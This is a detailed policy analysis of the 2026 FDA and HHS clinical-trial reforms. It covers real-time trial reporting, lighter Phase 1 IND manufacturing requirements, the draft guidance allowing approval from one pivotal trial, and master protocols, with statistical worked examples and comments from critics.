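On 28 April 2026 FDA announced two "real-time" clinical trials. AstraZeneca's TRAVERSE is a Phase 2 trial in people with untreated mantle cell lymphoma, a blood cancer. Its sites include MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas and the University of Pennsylvania. Amgen's STREAM-SCLC is an early trial in people with small cell lung cancer that has not spread widely. FDA had already received and checked signals from AstraZeneca's trial, but Amgen was still choosing its sites.

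In an ordinary trial, hospital staff copy data from medical records into a separate database. The sponsor collects the data from all the hospitals, checks and analyses them, and later sends the results to FDA. In the new arrangement, data can be sent as soon as staff enter them in the original record, Emma Meagher of the University of Pennsylvania told Schell in *3 Views From Inside FDA's RTCT Pilot*.

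FDA and the sponsor agree in advance on which safety and efficacy signals to report. Software from Paradigm Health then looks for them in patients' electronic records and sends them to both the sponsor and the agency. In remarks HHS collected, Paradigm's chief executive, Kent Thoelke, said this takes days rather than months. Thoelke has a commercial interest in this claim, and neither trial has yet shown that faster reporting leads to a faster decision.

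Public descriptions differ on what FDA sees. Thoelke spoke of signals that "happen to a patient", while a drug executive whom HHS also quoted described totals, such as the rate of side effects or the percentage of tumours that respond. Notices about individual patients raise different questions than running totals do about privacy and how reviewers might interpret the data.

FDA's announcement does not identify any decision that an AI model makes in either trial. Axios' *FDA to use AI to track clinical trials in real time* (2026) reported that the agency would use AI and other data tools to monitor trials, and Clinical Trials Arena's *FDA launches pilot for real time clinical trials* described Paradigm's software as automating data collection and analysis.

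FDA's leaders also presented the project as a way to keep up with China, according to Axios. FDA hopes live reporting will save time by shortening the pause between trial phases. It cannot shorten the wait for a first trial, because there is nothing to report until participants enrol.

### The risk of watching too closely

In *FDA Announces New Real-Time Clinical Trial Initiative to Expedite Development*, Tobolowsky and Valentine (2026), two lawyers who advise drug companies, welcomed the effort to reduce delays but raised several objections. They first asked how FDA could discuss results with a sponsor that is supposed to remain blinded. The people running a blinded trial do not know who is receiving the drug, so their hopes cannot affect how they treat patients or record symptoms. If FDA calls the sponsor about a promising signal, it may reveal information that the blinding was meant to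 hide.

Frequent checks can also make false positives more likely. Suppose a drug is useless and its sponsor tests the results once, at the end, with a false-positive rate of 5%. If the sponsor instead tests them five times at equal intervals, using the same threshold each time, and stops at the first apparent success, the chance of a false positive rises to about 14%. Statisticians can bring it back to 5% by requiring stronger evidence at each check, but they have to plan the checks in advance.

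Large trials often handle both problems with a data monitoring committee, a group of independent experts who may see the results while the sponsor stays blinded. Tobolowsky and Valentine wrote that FDA now seemed to have a similar role, and that it was unclear what would happen if the agency and the committee disagreed. They also warned that raw data can mislead. For example, a hospital may record a side effect wrongly and correct it only when the sponsor checks the entry.

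The main safeguard is that FDA sees only measures it agreed on with the sponsor beforehand. This makes it harder to search the data for a flattering result, but it does not limit how often someone looks at the data. Paul Burton, Amgen's chief medical officer, told Schell that patient safety and data integrity "remain central" and that the company wanted to find out whether the approach could work credibly in a limited pilot.

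The objections matter less for many early trials. When investigators raise the dose step by step, they already review each group's side effects before treating the next, and often everyone knows who is taking the drug. In such a trial, faster reporting could help FDA spot a danger sooner. But Marty Makary, then FDA's commissioner, wanted live reporting in all phases, including large blinded trials, where a false positive could help an ineffective drug reach the market.

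### The summer pilot

FDA planned to follow the two trials with a larger pilot. On 29 April, it published *AI-Enabled Optimization of Early-Phase Clinical Trials Pilot Program; Request for Information* (2026), which asked how AI could help sponsors recruit patients, choose doses, monitor safety and decide whether to move from Phase 1 to Phase 2. FDA also asked which trials the pilot should include, how long it should last and what to compare the results with. It sought advice on how to detect a model whose accuracy declines over time and how to check that AI works equally well for different patient groups.

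The notice never mentions real-time trials, although FDA's press release presents the notice as the next step towards them. The mismatch confused the industry. *FDA asked to clarify AI pilot objectives for early-phase clinical trials* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that almost 240 organisations and people sent comments. The biotechnology trade group BIO could not tell whether FDA mainly wanted to promote live reporting or AI in general. It also asked whether "real-time" data meant raw hospital records or data the sponsor had already checked.

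PhRMA, which represents large drug companies, wanted FDA to hold its own AI tools to the standards it sets for industry and to have people review the tools' output before it affects a decision. It also asked the agency to confirm that the pilot would not delay or replace ordinary meetings. The Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy doubted that the proposed three-to-six-month pilot would be long enough to learn much. Many early trials would still be enrolling patients when it ended.

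By early June, the project's two most prominent backers had also left FDA: Makary and Jeremy Walsh, the agency's chief AI officer. Schell wrote that no new champion had emerged. FDA had planned to publish its selection criteria in July and choose participants in August, but it extended the deadline for comments from 29 May to 29 June.

There is little sign that the pilot started on time. FDA's autumn overview of measures to speed up trials does not mention it, but gives detailed instructions for a different pilot, on preparing INDs. Schell wrote in *Washington's Clinical Trial Alphabet Soup* on 3 November that the real-time initiative consisted of two proof-of-concept trials and a request for information, and that any meaningful saving of time "remains to be demonstrated."

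## The June 2026 roadmap and what a Phase 1 application must contain

HHS published a 22-page roadmap with six aims alongside its announcement of 22 June. The department wants to modernise its requirements, tell companies more clearly what it expects, and encourage more efficient ways of running trials. It also wants to spend federal money on trials large and well designed enough to give an answer, make better use of existing data and technology, and make it easier for patients and health workers to take part.

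Almost any reform would fit these aims, so the individual commitments are a better guide to the plan. FDA made most of them.

| Body | Commitment | Legal status at launch |
|---|---|---|
| FDA | Lists of the manufacturing data a first trial needs | In effect, as advice |
| FDA | Phase 1 web page and contact centre | In effect |
| FDA | Advice on choosing a first dose with computer models | Draft guidance, comments until 24 July |
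| FDA | Advice on master protocols, which test several drugs or diseases under one plan | Draft guidance, comments until 24 August |
| FDA | Advice on approval from one main trial | Draft guidance, comments until 22 September |
| FDA | Reuse of earlier data for genome-editing therapies | Draft guidance |
| FDA | Less animal testing | Three earlier draft guidances |
| FDA | Pilot in which outside experts help prepare INDs | RFI, comments until 22 July |
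| FDA | One ethics board for all the sites of a trial | Rule under consideration |
| FDA | Tracker for protocol amendments | Plan |
| Office of Inspector General | Legal protection for payments to participants | RFI, comments until 24 August |
| NIH | Measures of how well trials are going | Planned RFI, no date |
| NIH | New application form for trial grants, updated safety-monitoring policy | Plan |
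| ONC | Link between health records and the federal trial registry | Possible future rule |
| ARPA-H | Research on predicting toxicity, gene therapies and manufacturing | Funding programmes |

The law firm Ropes & Gray pointed out that most of the plan consists of proposals, draft guidance, requests for information and voluntary pilots, none of which is legally binding. Binding rules take much longer to make. FDA proposed a rule on single ethics boards in September 2022 and was still working on it almost four years later.

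Legal status matters for payments to trial participants, for example. If the Office of Inspector General adds an exception to its regulations, a sponsor that meets the conditions can pay participants without fear of prosecution under the anti-kickback law. A bulletin would only tell the sponsor how officials mean to enforce the existing law.

In *FDA moves to accelerate US clinical development*, the law firm Hogan Lovells called the early-stage items the most concrete part of the launch and said that companies could act on several of them at once. The most detailed of these items covers the manufacturing part of an IND.

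### What FDA wants to know about the drug

HHS concedes in the roadmap that FDA has not clearly told sponsors what they need for a first trial. FDA now lists, requirement by requirement, what a first IND should contain and what sponsors can submit later. One list covers small molecules, and another covers antibodies and other proteins made in living cells.

Stability testing takes the most calendar time. A drug can lose strength or break down into harmful substances over time, so manufacturers store samples and test them at intervals. HHS says some companies submit more than six months of stability data when data for the planned length of the trial would be enough. FDA's *IND Applications for Clinical Investigations*, the web page that introduces the lists, says the first data may not even need to cover the whole trial. The maker of a small-molecule drug can submit the results it has, give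 other evidence that the drug will stay stable until the last dose, and commit to further testing. For proteins, FDA generally expects at least one month of data, provided the drug shows no sign of breaking down. In both cases, the data can come from an earlier, representative batch.

The sponsor does not need a finished commercial process or a final tablet either. Making millions of tablets often takes different equipment, and sometimes a different chemical route, than making a few thousand. For a first trial, FDA wants a brief description of the manufacturing process, preferably a flow diagram. The sponsor must also describe its test methods and set limits for quality and purity, but it does not have to validate the methods, which would mean running experiments to prove that each one gives accurate and repeatable results.

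Every drug also contains traces of other chemicals, such as leftover ingredients and by-products. FDA asks the sponsor to outline the impurities it has found or could expect, including any that might damage DNA. If the trial lasts 14 days or less, the sponsor can focus on the most worrying groups of DNA-damaging chemicals, but it needs to search more widely for a longer trial. The sponsor can do formal risk assessments later for metals and for nitrosamines, a family of chemicals that includes known carcinogens.

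FDA has kept the tests most directly related to safety. Makers of injected drugs must still test for sterility, and makers of antibodies grown in animal cells must show that their processes remove viruses. A sponsor must also describe any differences between the material it gave to animals and the material it will give to people.

### One company's file, before and after

Suppose the fifteen-person company with the bowel tablet plans a four-month first trial in which each volunteer takes the drug for up to 14 days. It made a small test batch of tablets on 1 December and the batch for the trial on 1 January. The table compares the file a cautious company might prepare with one that follows FDA's list.

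| Part of the file | Cautious version | Version that follows FDA's list |
|---|---|---|
| Stability | Six months of data on the trial's own batch | Three months of data on the test batch, evidence that the tablets will last four months, and a commitment to keep testing |
| Manufacturing | Planned commercial process, with limits for every step | Flow diagram, with limits only for steps that affect safety |
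| Test methods | Full validation | Short description of each method |
| Impurities | Full profile judged against the limits for marketed drugs, plus assessments of metals and nitrosamines | Outline of observed and likely impurities, with attention to those that could damage DNA |
| Dosage form | Final tablet | Any suitable tablet or capsule |

The cautious company has to wait until 1 July for its stability results. The other company could have its manufacturing section ready by 1 March, four months earlier. But if the last animal study finishes on 1 May, neither company can file before then, so the shorter section saves only two months.

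A company will eventually need validated methods and a commercial process for a drug that does well, though it can work on them while the trial runs, and it will never need them for a drug that fails. The Reagan-Udall Foundation's *Enhancing Early-Stage Drug Development in the United States* (2026) gives success rates for 2014 to 2021 of 63% from Phase 1 to Phase 2, 31% from Phase 2 to Phase 3, and 58% from Phase 3 to a marketing application. Together, these rates imply that only about 11 of every 100 drugs that enter Phase 1 reach an application. This is a good argument for FDA's approach, because a company that perfects its commercial process before the first trial will usually have wasted the money.

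### Reusing data from similar therapies

Cell and gene therapies are especially expensive to make, and companies often run a full set of tests for each new product. HHS wants sponsors to reuse data when two products share a well-understood method of manufacture or delivery. In a June draft that appears in FDA's *Phase 1 IND Guidance Documents*, the agency recommends using public knowledge and experience with a shared platform to support all three parts of an IND.

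Two treatments might use the same fatty particle to carry the same gene-editing enzyme into liver cells, and differ only in the short guide sequence that directs the enzyme to a particular gene. The maker of the second might cite its earlier tests of the particle and the enzyme, but it would still have to find out whether the new guide leads the enzyme to cut DNA in the wrong places.

HHS describes the draft as covering cell and gene therapies, but its title limits it to gene therapies that involve genome editing. The maker of a cell therapy that does not involve editing could use the draft's reasoning, but could not cite the draft to a reviewer as guidance written for that product.

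### New requirements or old ones

FDA had given sponsors much of this advice before. Its *Content and Format of Investigational New Drug Applications (INDs)* (1995) said that sponsors ordinarily did not need to submit validation data for a first trial, and that a very short trial needed very little stability data. The agency expected the whole file to fit into two or three thick ring binders. It also accepted draft toxicology reports, because sponsors often lost several months waiting for final versions.

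FDA also wrote in 1995 that sponsors had not always appreciated how flexible the rules were, and it hoped that clearer advice would bring drugs into trials sooner. HHS is making the same complaint 31 years later, which is a reason to doubt that explaining the rules again will be enough.

The agency now asks the makers of small molecules for more on stability than it did in 1995. It told sponsors then not to send the protocol for their stability studies, but now it expects the protocol and a commitment to future tests.

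More has changed for proteins. FDA warned in 1995 that some might need extra validation data even in Phase 1, but it now expects none. It also accepts a simpler stock of the cells that produce the drug. Sponsors can send stability updates and some safety results during the thirty-day review, if they arrange this before filing, instead of delaying the whole IND until the data arrive.

FDA took a similar approach to cell and gene therapies in May, when it published advice on manufacturing data for marketing applications. Cell & Gene (2026), a trade publication, noted that FDA had issued the document in a category reserved for existing practices and minor changes. The agency had previously granted the flexibility in the document case by case. Publishing it helps small companies that did not know what to ask for, even if the standard is the same.

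### Testing the 6-to-12-month estimate

HHS and FDA claim roughly the same time saving for several different things. In the roadmap, HHS says sponsors can save "up to 6 to 12 months" by limiting all their pre-IND work, including animal studies, to what a first trial needs. FDA attributes a saving of up to 12 months to the manufacturing section alone. Pharmaceutical Executive (2026), citing Reuters, reported that officials expected the pilot to save 6 to 12 months. These look more like one estimate used three times than separate savings a sponsor could add together. Neither agency gives a source or calculation for the estimate.

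HHS's other figures suggest that saving 12 months would be unusual. To save that much, a typical sponsor would have to cut nearly all of the 380 days between its request for a pre-IND meeting and its application. Some manufacturing work starts before the request, which leaves a little more room to save time.

*Why Biotech Companies Go to Australia to Test New Drugs* (2026), by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that supports TrialBlazer, estimates that Australia's lighter manufacturing requirements let companies start trials 6 to 9 months sooner than in the United States. It also charts a representative drug that takes about 26.5 months to go from selection to first dose in the United States and 19 months in Australia. Part of this 7.5-month gap comes from faster ethics review and site contracts. IFP puts Australia's total lead at 6 to 12 months, depending on the type of drug,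 so FDA's upper figure for manufacturing data alone is as large as the biggest lead IFP gives Australia for all the steps together. IFP's numbers are rough because it relied mainly on interviews with executives and investors, but it at least explains where they come from.

Makers of new protein or cell therapies are the most likely to save a lot of time, because these products often need a potency test, which measures whether the drug has its intended biological effect. IFP reports that developing and validating a new potency test can take six months to a year and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. For proteins, FDA may now accept early potency results if the company cannot finish the routine test before it files. A company that would otherwise have waited for that test could save six months or more. The maker of the bowel tablet would probably save less, and an experienced sponsor that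 already files short INDs would save nothing.

HHS also estimates that TrialBlazer could halve the time it takes to conduct clinical trials in the United States, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Proposes Expedited Investigational New Drug Pilot Program* (2026). A shorter manufacturing section cannot contribute to that reduction, because the company completes the section before the trial begins.

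### Why sponsors and reviewers may stay cautious

A company that runs an unnecessary stability study loses time and money, but it can plan for that loss, whereas submitting too little data may lead to a clinical hold. To a business with one drug and two years of cash, the extra study may seem the safer choice. FDA says stability data from the trial's own batch "may not be required", so a reviewer can still require them.

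In March 2026 the Reagan-Udall Foundation, a nonprofit that Congress created to support FDA's scientific work, held a private meeting of companies, hospitals, CROs, patient organisations and regulators. The trade group BIO paid for it. Participants said FDA's rules already allowed flexibility on manufacturing data, but that reviewers and sponsors applied it inconsistently. Sponsors often copied the animal studies in an earlier company's file, whether or not their own drug needed them. Reviewers in some FDA divisions accepted shorter packages that reviewers in other divisions would have refused.

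Sponsors told IFP much the same, saying that reviewers typically wanted several months of stability data before a first trial. The industry has an interest in blaming FDA, and neither group published a count of the reviewers' requests. Still, the complaint fits the history, because sponsors would have had less reason to exceed the 1995 guidance for three decades if reviewers had followed it closely.

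A small company can use the new lists at a pre-IND meeting to show the reviewer FDA's statement that validation data are not expected, and ask why its drug should be an exception. That is much easier than arguing from the general principle that data should suit the phase. Participants at the March meeting also wanted FDA to train its reviewers and rotate toxicology staff between divisions, so that similar drugs would get similar treatment.

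FDA could find out whether any of this works by comparing INDs from before and after June. It could count the pages of manufacturing data, the extra requests from reviewers and the holds for missing information. The March meeting recommended tracking trends in FDA's decisions on INDs. In Reagan-Udall Foundation's *Detailed Crosswalk* (2026), which matches the meeting's 17 recommendations to recent federal measures, this is one of only two with no match. (The other would protect Phase 1 sites from lawsuits.)

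### The web page and the contact centre

FDA also gathered its advice on first trials into a website called the Phase 1 IND Navigator, where small companies can find the existing rules, guidance documents and examples in one place. HHS says companies without regulatory staff may spend millions on advisers to find requirements that FDA has already published. The site has since gone live, and its pages include FDA's *Phase 1 IND Chemistry, Manufacturing, and Controls Flexibilities*.

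Sponsors can also phone or email a contact centre. Its staff answer general questions, such as which guidance applies, and pass questions about a particular drug or disease to the division that would review it. The centre does not replace the pre-IND meeting. If the bowel company wants to know whether three months of stability data is enough for its tablet, it still needs an answer from the reviewers.

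### Changes to the trial plan

Sponsors often want to amend the protocol after a trial has started. HHS cites its own study, which found that 45% of these amendments were "somewhat or completely avoidable". A related HHS study estimated that simpler protocols and fewer amendments could together cut the cost of bringing a drug to market by up to 22%. Both figures need some caution, because whether a change was avoidable is partly a matter of opinion, and many changes look foreseeable afterwards. HHS also does not separate first trials, in which investigators are supposed to learn and adjust, from large later trials, in which an amendment can affect hundreds of sites.

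IFP gives an example of how a rigid protocol causes trouble. Investigators traditionally treat three patients at each dose before moving to a higher one. If the first two show that a dose is too low to have any effect, the investigators must either give it to a third patient anyway or seek an amendment. The sponsor could avoid this by writing the protocol to let investigators raise the dose after two patients in that situation. FDA plans to advise sponsors on building in this kind of flexibility.

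For the amendments that remain, FDA plans an online tracker that will show a sponsor when reviewers have looked at a change and see no need to act. HHS acknowledges that sponsors do not always have to wait for FDA, but uncertainty can still delay them. Under the rules that FDA described in 1995, a sponsor can wait until its annual report to report some changes to a Phase 1 trial, if they do not affect critical safety checks. The tracker would shorten waits that FDA does not require, but it would not speed up approval by ethics boards, which can take longer when each hospital has its own board.

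### First reactions

IFP said TrialBlazer took real steps towards faster and cheaper first trials, but also wanted a new legal pathway for starting them. A guest columnist in Clinical Leader (2026) thought HHS had diagnosed the problem correctly but focused too much on preparing and reviewing INDs, and did little about the practical obstacles between an IND and the first patient. ACRO (2026), which represents CROs, welcomed the proposed pilot but feared it would add bureaucracy.

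BIO had reason to be pleased, since several of FDA's commitments resemble recommendations from the meeting BIO funded in March. Participants there praised Belgium for accepting short-term stability data along with a promise to keep testing, and FDA's lists are close to that approach. Patient organisations also took part, and the meeting's recommendations included giving patients' views more weight in early development. The Reagan-Udall Foundation matched that recommendation to a budget proposal on rare diseases, not to anything in TrialBlazer.

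Some early trials compare a new drug with an existing one. If the existing drug is approved in Europe but not in the United States, FDA still treats it as experimental and wants full manufacturing data, a requirement the industry has complained about. The Reagan-Udall Foundation puts the average cost of producing this data at $3.1 million per programme. FDA's small-molecule list lets sponsors simply name the source of a comparison drug that FDA has approved, but it offers no such shortcut for one approved only in Europe.

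By the autumn, FDA had opened the pilot to applications, and the navigator and contact centre were running. In its updated overview, FDA still described the June guidances on first doses, master protocols and evidence for approval as drafts, and it did not mention the amendment tracker. According to the Reagan-Udall Foundation, the government's 2026 list of planned regulations includes rules on single ethics boards and on expedited INDs for Phase 1 trials. If FDA completes these rules, they could change what sponsors and reviewers must do.

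## The June 2026 draft on approval from one main trial

FDA also used the June launch to revise its advice on how to prove that a drug works when a sponsor asks for permission to sell it. The new advice is a draft guidance, *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026). HHS announced that in many cases one high-quality late-stage trial with confirmatory evidence "will generally be sufficient." Confirmatory evidence means other data that support the trial's result, such as successful trials of the same drug in a related disease.

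### From two trials to one

Since 1962, the law has required companies to show substantial evidence of effectiveness from "adequate and well-controlled investigations." These trials separate a drug's effect from natural recovery, the placebo effect and biased observation, usually by comparing patients who get the drug with a randomly chosen control group. FDA generally interpreted the law as requiring at least two successful trials (Steinbrook, *Outrage of the Month*, 2026).

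In 1997 Congress allowed FDA to accept one trial plus confirmatory evidence. FDA explained this option in guidance in 1998 and in drafts in 2019 and 2023. It discussed the two-trial option before the one-trial option in the 2019 draft and reversed the order in the June 2026 draft.

The new draft is stricter in one respect, because it says that a sponsor with a single trial must always provide confirmatory evidence. FDA had previously said that one large trial at many hospitals could be the legal and scientific equivalent of two trials, but it has dropped this idea because it may have caused confusion.

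Companies were already winning approval with one main trial. *Assessment of Clinical Trials Supporting US Food and Drug Administration Approval* reports that the share of approvals with at least two main trials fell from 81% in 1995–1997 to 60% in 2005–2007 and then 53% in 2015–2017. Narayan, Irvin and colleagues (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, found that 69% of new drugs approved in 2024 had only one.

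These two studies must have counted trials differently, because Narayan and colleagues report that 59% of the drugs approved in 2016 had three or more trials, while the earlier study found that only 53% had two or more at about that time. The fall since 2016 may therefore be smaller than Narayan and colleagues report, but both studies show the same trend. The law firm Latham & Watkins, in *FDA Revises Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness*, likewise considers the draft largely a statement of existing practice.

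### What counts as confirmatory evidence

How much confirmatory evidence a sponsor needs depends on how convincing its trial is. If the trial is sound but unremarkable, FDA wants strong confirmatory evidence, which generally means data from other well-controlled trials.

Suppose the bowel company's tablet is approved for ulcerative colitis, and the company now wants to sell it for Crohn's disease, the other main inflammatory bowel disease. It could run one trial in Crohn's disease and cite its earlier trials as confirmatory evidence. FDA's reviewers would ask how similar the two diseases are, whether the tablet works the same way in both, and whether the trials measured similar outcomes.

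For its first approval, the company has no earlier trials to cite. It might point to approved drugs that work the same way, and its case would be stronger if several such drugs had consistent results. But using another company's data can delay an application or require patent certifications. The maker of a new antibody normally needs the other company's permission to rely on that data.

A sponsor without strong confirmatory evidence needs a "highly persuasive" trial. FDA expects such a trial to enroll a broad group of patients at several sites, measure an outcome that matters to them, such as survival, and lose track of very few participants. The results should also be consistent across related outcomes and different kinds of patient. If the trial meets these standards, the early-phase data that justified starting it may be enough confirmatory evidence. A trial that runs in several countries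 should include a sufficient number of American patients, so a company can't rely on a trial conducted almost entirely in China.

FDA allows weaker confirmation for some serious or rare diseases, especially those without good treatments. If a single faulty gene causes a disease, laboratory evidence that the drug corrects the fault may count. Records showing how quickly untreated patients usually die may also count, as long as the sponsor has not already used them as its control group. The draft is narrower here than the February article in which FDA's leaders announced the policy. That article, *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (Prasad and Makary, 2026), listed mechanistic science and animal models among the ordinary kinds of confirmatory evidence.

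### The arithmetic of one trial and two

Trials usually split the 5% false-positive rate evenly between false benefit and false harm, so a useless drug has a 2.5% (1 in 40) chance of appearing to work in any one trial. If FDA requires success in two independent trials, the chance is 0.025 × 0.025, or 1 in 1,600.

The second trial also makes it harder for an effective drug to pass. If each trial has 90% power, both will succeed only 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9).

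A sponsor can get the same protection against chance from one trial by setting a stricter threshold. The number of participants a trial needs is proportional to (a + b)², where a depends on the threshold and b on the power. At the usual threshold, a is 1.96, and at 1 in 1,600 it is 3.23. For 90% power, b is 1.28. A trial with the stricter threshold therefore needs (3.23 + 1.28)² ÷ (1.96 + 1.28)², or about 1.9 times as many participants. The table assumes that an ordinary trial with 90% power needs 500 participants.

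| Design | Participants | Chance that a useless drug passes | Chance that a working drug passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trial, usual threshold | 500 | 1 in 40 | 90% |
| One trial, usual threshold | 1,000 | 1 in 40 | Over 99% |
| Two trials, both must succeed | 1,000 in total | 1 in 1,600 | 81% |
| One trial, strict threshold | 500 | 1 in 1,600 | 51% |
| One trial, strict threshold | 800 | 1 in 1,600 | 81% |
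| One trial, strict threshold | 1,000 | 1 in 1,600 | 91% |

A larger trial protects against false positives only if the sponsor also sets a stricter threshold for statistical significance. With both changes, one trial of 800 people matches two trials of 500 people each on the rates of false positives and false negatives.

Whether 1 in 40 is good enough depends on how many of the drugs in late trials work. Suppose 1,000 drugs reach that stage and 100 of them work. With one trial each, 90 of the working drugs and about 22 useless ones would pass, so about a fifth of the drugs that passed would be useless. If 500 of the drugs worked, 450 of them and about 12 useless ones would pass, and fewer than 3% of the drugs that passed would be useless.

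FDA likewise warns in the draft that the usual threshold may be too loose when scientists do not understand the disease or the drug well, but it does not name a stricter one. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026) notes that FDA may also accept a looser threshold in some circumstances.

The two-trial rule has statistical faults of its own. It passes or fails each trial on its p-value, which is the chance of a result at least this favourable if the drug does nothing. The cut-off is 0.025. In an example from *The harmonic mean χ² test to substantiate scientific findings* (2019), two trials with p-values of 0.024 each pass, while a pair with 0.026 and 0.001 fails, although the second pair is stronger evidence that the drug works. *Beyond the Two-Trials Rule* (2023) proposes combining the p-values into one measure of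 the total evidence.

The rule also offers less protection if a company can keep running trials. A company that ran five trials of a useless drug would have about a 1 in 170 chance of at least two successes. *Regulators, Pivotal Clinical Trials, and Drug Regulation in the Age of COVID-19* points out that no American law sets the share of trials that must succeed, and that about half the trials submitted for 12 antidepressants were negative. FDA says in the draft that it will consider all relevant trials, including failed ones.

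### What a second trial can catch

A stricter threshold protects only against chance findings. Suppose the bowel tablet causes a harmless but noticeable side effect, so many patients guess they are taking the real drug and report feeling better. A trial of 10,000 people would measure this bias very precisely and could pass any threshold.

A second trial with the same design could repeat the mistake, so FDA considers two different trials potentially more persuasive than two identical ones. The company might run one trial that relies on patients' reports of their symptoms and another in which specialists examine the bowel without knowing who took the drug. Using different hospitals and investigators would also help expose errors in how one team ran its trial.

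A second trial also provides more safety data. If half of the 500 participants take the drug, a side effect that affects one person in 500 has about a 39% chance of appearing at least once. With two such trials, the chance rises to 63%. FDA says a sponsor may need a larger, longer or additional trial for safety, even if one trial is enough to show that the drug works.

### When trials disagree

*From Signal to Certainty* (Cazzola, Stolz and colleagues, 2026) argues for keeping two trials in chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lung disease that varies greatly between patients. Its best example is the antibody itepekimab, which reduced flare-ups by 27% compared with placebo in one large trial but had no significant effect in a parallel trial. Under a one-trial policy, a company could have run only the first trial.

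But a failed second trial does not prove that the first was wrong. If each trial has 90% power, a drug that works as well as expected will succeed in one and fail in the other 18% of the time, compared with about 5% for a drug that doesn't work. Itepekimab may have a smaller benefit than the first trial suggested, or may help only some patients. Doctors learned from the second trial that the benefit was uncertain, which is useful to know even if the drug has some effect.

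Second trials can also fail because they are too small. Successful trials tend to overestimate a drug's benefit, since a lucky result is more likely to pass the threshold for success. If a sponsor uses that estimate to plan the next trial, it may recruit too few people, as *Combining Evidence from Clinical Trials in Conditional or Accelerated Approval* (2021) explains.

A second trial also protects patients only if FDA acts on the result. *Should the two‐trial paradigm still be the gold standard in drug assessment?* cites aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug tested in two identically designed trials, one positive and one negative. FDA approved it anyway under its accelerated programme, which lets drugs reach patients before their benefit is certain.

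Some approvals based on a single trial did not last. In 2017 FDA approved the cancer drug pembrolizumab for certain stomach cancers after a trial in 259 patients without a control group. According to *Randomization in phase II trials*, that approval ended five years later, after a randomised trial found the drug ineffective in advanced stomach cancer. *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* reports that 31 accelerated approvals for cancer treatments had ended by August 2025, and that 23 of them had relied on trials without a control group. These cases show the risk of uncontrolled trials in particular, so they are weaker evidence against relying on the kind of large randomised trial that FDA describes in the draft.

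A more direct concern is whether FDA will insist on the confirmatory evidence. Cazzola and colleagues cite a study of 185 single-trial approvals between 2015 and 2023, which found that only 19.5% referred to supporting evidence. FDA may have considered such evidence without recording it, or treated one large trial as equal to two. Since FDA no longer treats them as equal, reviewers should have to name the confirmatory evidence each time, which would make it easier to check whether the policy is being followed.

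### The case made by FDA's leaders, and the critics

In their February article, Makary, then FDA commissioner, and Vinay Prasad, then head of the agency's centre for vaccines and other biological products, called the two-trial standard a "dogma". They argued that the standard made sense when scientists knew less biology and companies might test substances with little chance of working. Companies now usually know what a drug is supposed to do in the body, they argued, and can check whether it does. They also wrote that a main trial costs $30 million to $150 million and can take years.

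Their argument is strongest for drugs with large effects and a well-understood mechanism. They cited imatinib, a leukaemia drug that FDA approved in 2001 based on blood counts and that later visibly lowered national death rates. They also said that two badly designed trials can mislead as easily as one, and that reviewers could examine a single trial more closely. They would still consider asking for another trial if a drug's mechanism was vague or if the first trial measured a short-term or indirect outcome.

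The biological case for relying on one trial is weaker in many other diseases. Cazzola and colleagues write that treatment effects in COPD are often modest and that few biological markers reliably predict who will benefit. They would accept a single trial under strict conditions, including a clear benefit that is consistent across groups of patients. Otherwise, they want a second trial or an equally demanding study after approval.

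Former officials objected mainly to how FDA made the change. In *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026), Peter Pitts, a former associate commissioner, asked whether Makary and Prasad had consulted anyone and said FDA should have published a draft guidance at the same time. Richard Pazdur, who had long led the agency's cancer work, said the policy and the way it became public were among his reasons for leaving. Robert Califf, a former commissioner, found the scientific factors in Makary and Prasad's article reasonable but wanted more detail. In its newsletter, *Worst Pills, Best Pills*, the consumer group Public Citizen called for rigorous and consistent standards for all new products.

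The June draft supplied much of the missing detail and does not contain the word "default". By then Makary had left, and Latham & Watkins describes Prasad as a former official too. In late November, two months after the comment deadline, FDA still listed the document as a revised draft.

Companies that also sell in Europe may save less than FDA's leaders hope, because any that need a second trial for approval there would still have to pay for it. Cazzola and colleagues describe two positive trials as the European regulator's reference standard, although 45% of the new active substances approved there between 2012 and 2016 had a single main trial.

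### Several trials under one plan

FDA's other late-stage draft from June is about master protocols, which let related trials share hospitals, staff, data systems and sometimes a control group. In a basket trial, investigators test one drug in several diseases or subtypes of a disease. In an umbrella trial, they test several drugs, usually in one disease. In a platform trial, they also test several drugs, but can add or drop drugs while the trial runs.

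An umbrella trial of three tablets for ulcerative colitis might look like this:

| Group | Treatment | Participants | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tablet A | 100 | Group 4 |
| 2 | Tablet B | 100 | Group 4 |
| 3 | Tablet C | 100 | Group 4 |
| 4 | Placebo | 100 | Shared control |

Three separate trials of this size would need 600 people, including 300 on placebo. The umbrella trial needs 400, and each participant has a three-in-four chance of receiving a drug instead of one in two. The sponsors also avoid setting up trial sites at the same hospitals three times. HHS expects such savings to produce the evidence FDA needs sooner.

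Because the three tablets share a control group, their results are not independent. If the placebo patients do unusually badly by chance, all three tablets will look better than they are. A success for tablet A is therefore weaker support for a similar tablet B than a success in a separate trial would be. This matters if the maker of tablet B wants to use tablet A's result as confirmatory evidence under the one-trial draft.

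Master protocols also take more planning, and competing companies have to agree on which patients to enroll, which outcomes to measure and who controls the data. A company with one drug will benefit most if it can join a trial that a hospital network has already set up.

### NIH and underpowered trials

While FDA prepares to accept fewer trials, NIH wants to avoid spending its money on small, underpowered ones.

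If investigators ran the 500-person trial from the earlier example with only 125 people, its power would fall from 90% to about 37%, so they would probably miss a real benefit. If they did find one at the usual threshold, they would overestimate it by at least a fifth, because a result that matched the true benefit would be too small to meet that threshold.

NIH plans a semi-structured application form for clinical trials. Applicants would give some information in a common format so that reviewers could more easily judge whether a trial is likely to matter. HHS does not say whether the form will include a power calculation or set a minimum level of power.

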